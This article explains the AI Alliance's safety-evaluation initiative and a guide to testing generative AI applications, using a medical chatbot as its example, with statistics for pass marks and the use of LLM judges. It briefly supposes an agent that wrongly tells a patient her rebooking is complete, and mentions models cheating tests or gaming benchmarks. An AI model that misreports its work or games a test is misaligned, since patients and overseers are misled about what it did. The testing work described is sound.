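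Respondents most often asked for better safety evaluations, because they did not trust the existing benchmarks. The next most common requests were for automated red-teaming, in which a program attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and then for better guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs.

The survey covered only members of an alliance for open AI, so it can't represent the industry, and it may not represent the alliance either. About half the respondents, or 55 people, came from enterprises, but enterprises made up only 19 per cent of the alliance's roughly 140 members, or about 27 organisations. Either several people answered from the same company or some start-ups counted themselves as enterprises. The two-thirds figure also reflects the products these organisations were considering, mostly chatbots and assistants, and has little bearing on whether the weights of powerful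 models are safe to release. The request for better evaluations is more convincing because it came from people trying to use the benchmarks.

### The Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative

The group was already working on such evaluations, which measure how a model or application responds to chosen inputs. It put up a first project website in October 2024, and in February 2025 the alliance announced the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the AI Alliance's *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)*, the aim was to let developers with little experience find and run the evaluations they need.

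The plan had four parts. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions:

1. A taxonomy lists what can be measured, including safety, usefulness and speed. The hospital's developers pick out false medical statements and leaks of private data.
2. Evaluators are the programs that do the measuring. One might send the chatbot 200 medical questions and count the false answers. A set of evaluators can form a benchmark.
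3. Leaderboards show how popular open models score, so the developers can choose a model to start from.
4. The reference stack is a standard set of software for running evaluators. The developers download the ones they chose and run them on their own tuned model, first during development and later while patients use it.

The last part matters because a public score describes the original model, and tuning can change its behaviour. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* (2025), a set of slides from March, proposed building on existing work where possible. The taxonomy would combine risk lists from IBM, Meta and the industry benchmarking group MLCommons, and the stack would use open-source tools such as Unitxt and lm-evaluation-harness.

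Much less of this is visibly finished. The first version of AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations* (2024) set out the four parts and promised links to code and leaderboards "as they become available". One working tool, SafetyBAT, which checks whether safety benchmarks agree, was online before the Paris announcement. If one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, a team should find out why before it trusts either. SafetyBAT directly addresses the distrust members had reported, but it is only a small part of the plan. The alliance also invited outside proposals for evaluations and started a project to rank safety concerns by field, according to AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety*. These pages give no figures for how many developers use any of this work.

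The group's other main product is the *AI Trust and Safety User Guide*, an introduction for teams that are new to the subject. Its chapter *Exploring AI Trust and Safety* describes the new security problems that AI brings and existing frameworks, including the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, Mozilla's advice on trustworthy AI and MLCommons's AILuminate benchmarks.

The alliance credits both the guide and the evaluations website to the working group as a whole. As co-leader, Wampler presumably helped to shape them, but there is no record of which parts he wrote. His contribution is much clearer in the guide to testing AI applications, which he started. The initiative has since moved in that direction. According to the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects*, it now focuses on how ordinary software developers can adapt AI evaluation tools to test their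 own applications, rather than on the full set of taxonomies and leaderboards.

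## Testing applications built on generative AI

In September 2024 Wampler told The AI Conference in San Francisco that automated testing of probabilistic systems was "dang hard". A developer who swaps one language model for another wants to know whether the new one is better in their application and whether anything that used to work has broken. Existing benchmarks, fixed sets of examples that yield a score, can't show either because they cover subjects as broad as mathematics or hate speech. Wampler asked whether narrower benchmarks would help, and appealed to data scientists for statistical advice.

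Data scientists are comfortable with a test score of 85 per cent and ask whether it is good enough for the purpose, while developers want every test to either pass or fail.

In a talk on 24 January 2025, *Generative AI*, Wampler (2025) offered a list of partial answers and warned that this was not a "problem solved!" talk. He also started an open guide at the AI Alliance, with code that readers can run. Its title has changed several times. An early one was probably *Developer Testing for Generative AI Applications*, which still appears in a copy of the AI Alliance's *README for Developer Testing for GenAI Applications*. Version 0.2.0, which Wampler announced around September 2025, was titled *Achieving Confidence in Enterprise AI Applications* and included a working example. In 2026 the guide became the AI Alliance's *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*, with new chapters on agents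 and many passages still marked "TODO".

In his Applied ML Conference talk *Lessons Learned Writing Unit Tests for Chatbots*, Wampler (2026) summarized the project in two lessons: restoring determinism where possible and adapting benchmarks for the rest.

### A chatbot that sorts messages

The guide's main example is a chatbot for patients of a medical practice. The AI Alliance chose it as a worst case, because patients can type anything and a bad answer could harm them. The alliance's *The Healthcare ChatBot Example Application and Exercises* forbids using the chatbot in real healthcare.

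Many patients ask for the same few things, such as a repeat prescription or a new appointment time. For these requests the model doesn't write the reply. It only sorts the message and picks out some details. If a patient writes that her heart has been racing and she is short of breath since she started a new drug, the model should return this:

```json
{"label": "emergency", "prescription": "_P_", "body-part": "heart"}
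```

Here `_P_` stands for the name of the drug. Ordinary code reads the label and sends a fixed reply, in this case to call 911, the US emergency number. A programmer can test that code in the usual way, by giving it the label "emergency" and checking the reply. Only the choice of label is still random. Wampler found that even small models easily recognise the many ways of asking for a refill, and he suggested that a first release could just sort messages and pass them to the right person or system.

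A chatbot that sends fixed replies can still send the wrong one. If the model labels 99 per cent of messages correctly, 100 out of 10,000 messages get the wrong reply. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 are real emergencies and that the error rate is the same for every kind of message. The chatbot then misses one emergency and mislabels 99 other messages, for instance by telling a patient who only wants a refill to call 911. The patient with the missed emergency might be told that her refill is on its way. The overall figure of 99 per cent gives every error the same weight, but a practice would probably accept many more false alarms to avoid missing one emergency.

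According to the AI Alliance's *README for Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*, the 2026 version of the chatbot has a default confidence threshold of 0.9. An application can use such a threshold to handle doubtful messages differently, for instance by passing them to a nurse. This helps only if the model's confidence is realistic, so that about nine in ten labels given with 0.9 confidence are correct. The team has to test that too.

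Some messages don't fit the original design, which gives each message one label and assumes that a refill request contains nothing else that needs an answer. A patient might ask for a refill and mention in the same message that her tongue is swelling. The alliance leaves a version with several labels as an exercise. Other questions have no fixed reply, so the model has to write one. Wampler acknowledged in 2025 that the project still had to learn how to test those cases.

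### Building a unit benchmark

A unit test checks one narrow behaviour of a program. Wampler's unit benchmark also covers one narrow behaviour, but with many examples and a score. The AI Alliance's *Unit Benchmarks* builds three for the chatbot, one each for emergencies, refills and everything else.

Some independent evidence suggests that teams need their own tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) says that in a Singapore pilot that tested 17 generative AI applications, teams rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark questions, except to check content safety in applications for the public.

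The first step is to collect questions with known answers. Records of real conversations would be ideal, but privacy law may rule them out, and sorting them takes time. The alliance therefore asks a model to invent the questions. In its prompt for emergencies, the alliance gives 16 sample messages and requests at least 100 more, each with the correct label. The number 100 is arbitrary. The alliance suggests tens of questions for simple behaviours and thousands for complex ones. A small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, rarely produced the full 100, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b produced more than 100.

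Invented data contains mistakes. Some refill requests turned up in the emergency file, for example. In the second step, a "teacher" model rates each pair of question and answer from 1 (bad) to 5 (great). The alliance published the ratings from one run:

| Benchmark | Pairs rated | Rated 5 | Rated 4 or lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies | 191 | 168 | 23 |
| Refills | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| Everything else | 173 | 168 | 5 |
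| Total | 472 | 444 | 28 |

Although 94 per cent of the pairs got the top rating, gpt-oss-20b both wrote and rated them, so the figure largely measures the model's consistency with itself. The alliance used one model for simplicity and recommends a different teacher model for real use. The ratings also apply only to the test questions, not to the chatbot's performance on them. The emergency pairs were the most ambiguous, and the teacher model didn't identify some of them as emergencies. A clinician should settle those cases, because the chatbot's score depends on what the team counts as an emergency.

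The perfect result for refills may be a bad sign, because if all 108 requests are easy to recognise, a chatbot can score highly on them and still fail on the unusual phrasings that real patients use. For this reason, the alliance suggests that pairs with low ratings might make good test cases. It also revised the data for the chatbot's automated tests as it learned more during development.

In the third step, ordinary code sends each question to the chatbot and compares the label it returns with the expected one. The cost comes from the model calls, since 100 benchmarks with 100 questions each need 10,000 of them. The alliance recommends running only the relevant benchmarks after a small change and the full set before merging the change into the main code. Developers can use a cheaper model for everyday runs, but they need to run the final acceptance tests on the model that patients will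 use.

### Choosing a pass mark

The last step turns the score into a pass or a fail. Wampler's 2026 slides cover it in one line, "Decide what 'pass' means…". An early version of the guide's statistics chapter, the AI Alliance's *Statistical Tests*, proposed accepting results within a measurable confidence window and noted that Netflix had done something similar with its recommendation systems. For the mathematics, Wampler and the alliance both refer readers to a paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic.

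Suppose the practice wants the chatbot to label at least 92 per cent of refill requests correctly, and it gets 95 out of 100 test questions right. Another 100 questions might have given 91 or 97. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions and estimates how far the score could be from the true one. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

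| Correct | Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Above 92%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 2.2 points | 90.7–99.3% | Unclear |
| 380 of 400 | 95% | 1.1 points | 92.9–97.1% | Yes |

With 100 questions, a true score below 92 per cent is still plausible, but with 400 the whole interval is above 92 per cent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions, and so four times as many model calls.

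The formula is an approximation that gets worse when there are few errors. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate in such cases, runs from 88.8 to 97.8 per cent in the first case and from 92.4 to 96.7 in the second, so the verdicts stay the same. When there are no errors at all, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width. In that case, n correct answers in a row rule out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in 100, the practice would therefore need about 300 emergency questions without a miss. The alliance's file has 191 pairs, so even a perfect run could not rule out a miss rate of 1.6 per cent.

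The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Twelve of the 16 sample emergencies in the alliance's prompt are four complaints, each written three ways: on its own, with "What should I do?" added, and with a request for a referral. A model that recognises one version will probably recognise the other two, so the three questions give little more information than one. In one reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. If it only doubled here, 380 out of 400 would be no better evidence than 95 out of 100.

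Asking the same questions again helps less than writing new ones. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, four answers to each question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), while four times as many questions would cut it to a quarter.

No formula can make invented questions resemble real ones. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. The interval covers the second, but only for questions similar to those gpt-oss-20b wrote. It may not apply to questions from patients who misspell the names of their drugs or write in Spanish.

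Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, makes test results more repeatable. Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Say a model choosing between two labels gets one message right 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. At temperature zero it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so the test no longer describes a chatbot that runs at a higher temperature. A chatbot that only assigns labels could also run at zero for patients, and the test would then match its actual use. Even at temperature zero, rounding in the model's arithmetic can change the output, a problem that Jiayi Yuan and colleagues examine in a paper listed on the AI Alliance's *References* page.

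Miller's paper also helps answer Wampler's original question of whether a new model is better than the old one. Suppose the old model gets 372 of 400 questions right and the new one gets 380. If the scores are treated as independent, the difference is 2 points with an interval from −1.3 to 5.3, so the new model could be worse. Because both models answered the same questions, the developer can instead compare them question by question. If the new model fixed ten errors and introduced two, the interval is 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the improvement is probably real. This comparison also identifies the two questions that only the new model got wrong, which may matter more than the average score if, for example, one of them describes chest pain.

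### Interfaces, compilers and planners

Wampler recommends putting a generative model behind a well-defined interface, so that the rest of the application receives only a few permitted kinds of answer. Tools such as Pydantic AI can reject output of the wrong type, for instance a label that isn't on the permitted list. During most tests, the programmer replaces the model with a fake that always gives the same answer. The AI Alliance's *Architecture and Design for Testing* presents this approach as a new use of an old software design principle, since it limits how much of the program needs special treatment. The approach can't show whether the real model chooses the right label, and Wampler noted that randomness returns in the acceptance tests, which use the real model.

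Other programs can check some kinds of model output. If a model writes code, a compiler can find invalid syntax, a scanner can look for security holes, and the developer's tests can check what the code does. A planning engine can check a plan. A simulator can test a proposed chemical process, and Wampler thought it might be more efficient to have a model suggest ideas for the simulator to test than to search with the simulator alone. He also suggested, as he had in his 2024 talk, leaving logic and planning entirely to conventional tools.

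These checks cover only what the tool can measure. If a manager asks for last month's sales and the model writes a database query for this month's, the query is still valid and runs without errors. For this case, Wampler suggested a unit benchmark made from logged queries, each paired with a request in plain English. The test should compare the results of the generated and logged queries, not their text, because the same query can be written correctly in many ways.

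### A larger model as judge

A compiler can't check an AI application's reply to a patient who asks whether she can take a drug with food. Wampler tests such replies by sending the question and the reply to a larger model, which is prompted to rate the reply as good or bad. A bad rating fails the test. The larger model also gives a reason for its rating, which helps the developer find the fault. A company may use a small model for its customers to save money, but it can afford a larger one for tests because it runs tests less often.

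LLM judges tend to favour longer answers and the first of two answers, and they struggle to assess mathematics and reasoning, according to Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers* (2025). The Learning Agency's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a 2025 study in which eight models compared answers to multi-step problems. They often favoured the stronger model's answer even when it was wrong. This is a problem for Wampler's method, because a team deciding whether to switch to a stronger model could get a favourable result that the model's answers don't justify.

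Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't correct a judge's errors. If 95 per cent of the chatbot's replies are good, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of the good replies and 5 per cent of the bad ones, it will approve 90.5 per cent of all replies. The chatbot will then fail a 92 per cent pass mark that it should have met. A larger benchmark would only make the wrong figure more precise.

The AI Alliance's *Evaluating Agents*, drawing on advice from Anthropic, warns that model judges are random and expensive and need careful calibration by human experts. The alliance also recommends EvalAssist, an IBM tool in which users write and refine their own criteria. EvalAssist can score answers singly or in pairs, according to the alliance's *LLM-as-a-Judge Without the Headaches*. Scoring answers singly avoids the judge's preference for the first answer, while a team comparing pairs can run each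 comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* gives an example of a calibration set with 10 good answers and 20 bad ones, which the team labels itself. Thirty answers are enough to identify a very poor judge but too few to confirm that a judge is good. If the judge agrees with the team on 27 of the 30, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 per cent.

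### Testing agents

The first chatbot could sort messages but couldn't act on them. The AI Alliance's *Testing Agents* describes the alliance's newer version, ChatBotAgent, as a way to handle the workflows that the first could not. ChatBotAgent can book, move and cancel appointments, which takes several steps.

Suppose a patient asks to move her appointment from Tuesday at 10:00 to Wednesday at 11:00. The agent books Wednesday, doesn't cancel Tuesday and tells her that everything is arranged. A judge that reads only the conversation would probably approve, but a few lines of ordinary code can open the appointments file and find two bookings instead of one.

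The appointment system's firm rules make testing easier. Appointments start on the hour, on weekdays that are not common US holidays, with one patient per slot. The alliance tests these rules with conventional unit tests. They would also suit property-based testing, since no sequence of requests should put two patients in the same slot. The code that stores appointments can enforce that limit whatever the model does.

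*Evaluating Agents* recommends using such code-based checks wherever possible, then model judges, and human experts only sparingly. Developers should check the outcome without requiring a particular order of steps, because an agent may find a route that nobody expected. They should also include cases where the agent ought to do nothing, and look for ways it could cheat the test. Between 20 and 50 tasks from real failures are enough to start. Agents can't safely practise on a hospital's live systems, so many of these tests need simulated systems, sometimes with a second model playing the patient.

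For agents, reliability over repeated attempts matters more than a single average score suggests. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, which is the relevant figure for a programmer who can pick the best of three drafts. Its chance of succeeding all three times is only 73 per cent, and this figure matters more to a medical practice, where each patient expects her booking to work.

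Agents have also changed who writes the tests. In January 2025 Wampler doubted that many models were good at writing powerful tests, though he thought they did a reasonable job of writing code to pass tests written by people. That doubt is now out of date, because agents complete long programming tasks that include writing and running tests. *TDD inside the agent loop*, part of a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes workflows in which the AI writes the failing test first. In one, a person reviews the test before the AI writes the code, and in another the agent does everything.

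Human review of the generated tests is worth keeping. Suppose a shop offers a discount on orders above 5000 cents, but the model also applies it to orders of exactly 5000. If the model writes both the test and the code, both contain the same mistake and the test passes. Someone who knows what the shop intended can spot the mistake by reading one line of the test.

### Tuning until the benchmark passes

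In ordinary test-driven development, programmers change the code when a test fails. Wampler's most radical idea is to write a unit benchmark for a model's behaviour and then tune the model until it passes. He called this "coercing" the desired behaviour instead of verifying it.

His 2024 talk shows what this might look like in practice. InstructLab, an open-source tool from IBM and Red Hat, lets a developer add a few questions and answers on a topic, generate more examples from them, and tune a compressed model on a laptop. A server then repeats the process with a more powerful teacher model. Wampler liked the small steps but complained that it was still easy to miss regressions in older, unchanged topics.

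The AI Alliance's *From Testing to Tuning* presents the proposal as speculation. The team would still run tests after each round of tuning, using the benchmarks for the new behaviour and all the earlier ones. One candidate method is reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a program grades the model's answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Sorting patients' messages meets the method's two requirements: the questions have definite answers, and the model is already right some of the time, which gives training correct answers to reinforce.

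A model may learn to pass the benchmark without learning the task. Half of the 16 sample emergencies contain the word "severe". A model tuned on questions like these could learn to look for that word, pass the benchmark, and miss a patient who writes that her left arm has gone numb. Keeping some questions out of the training data is essential but may not be enough, because questions generated from the same prompt share the same patterns. The final test should use a different source, such as real messages or cases written by doctors.

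Tuning a model "until it passes" is also risky because it can pass by luck. If the pass mark is 92 out of 100, a model with a true score of 90 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of passing. If a team tuned it five times without improving it and used 100 fresh questions each time, the chance of at least one pass would be about 86 per cent. Requiring the whole interval to be above the pass mark makes lucky passes much rarer, and a final set of questions that the team uses only once would catch most of the rest.

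*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes several ways Anthropic trained older Claude models to behave better. Training on cases like those in one test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

For refill requests, a medical practice may need only the narrow result. If the benchmark resembles what patients write, a model that improves on similar messages has improved at the task. But some benchmarks stand for something broader, such as never giving dangerous advice. A model can learn to refuse 400 dangerous requests from such a benchmark and still comply with the next one. Running the old benchmarks after each round of tuning would not reveal this, because they cover only the failures that somebody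 has already thought of.
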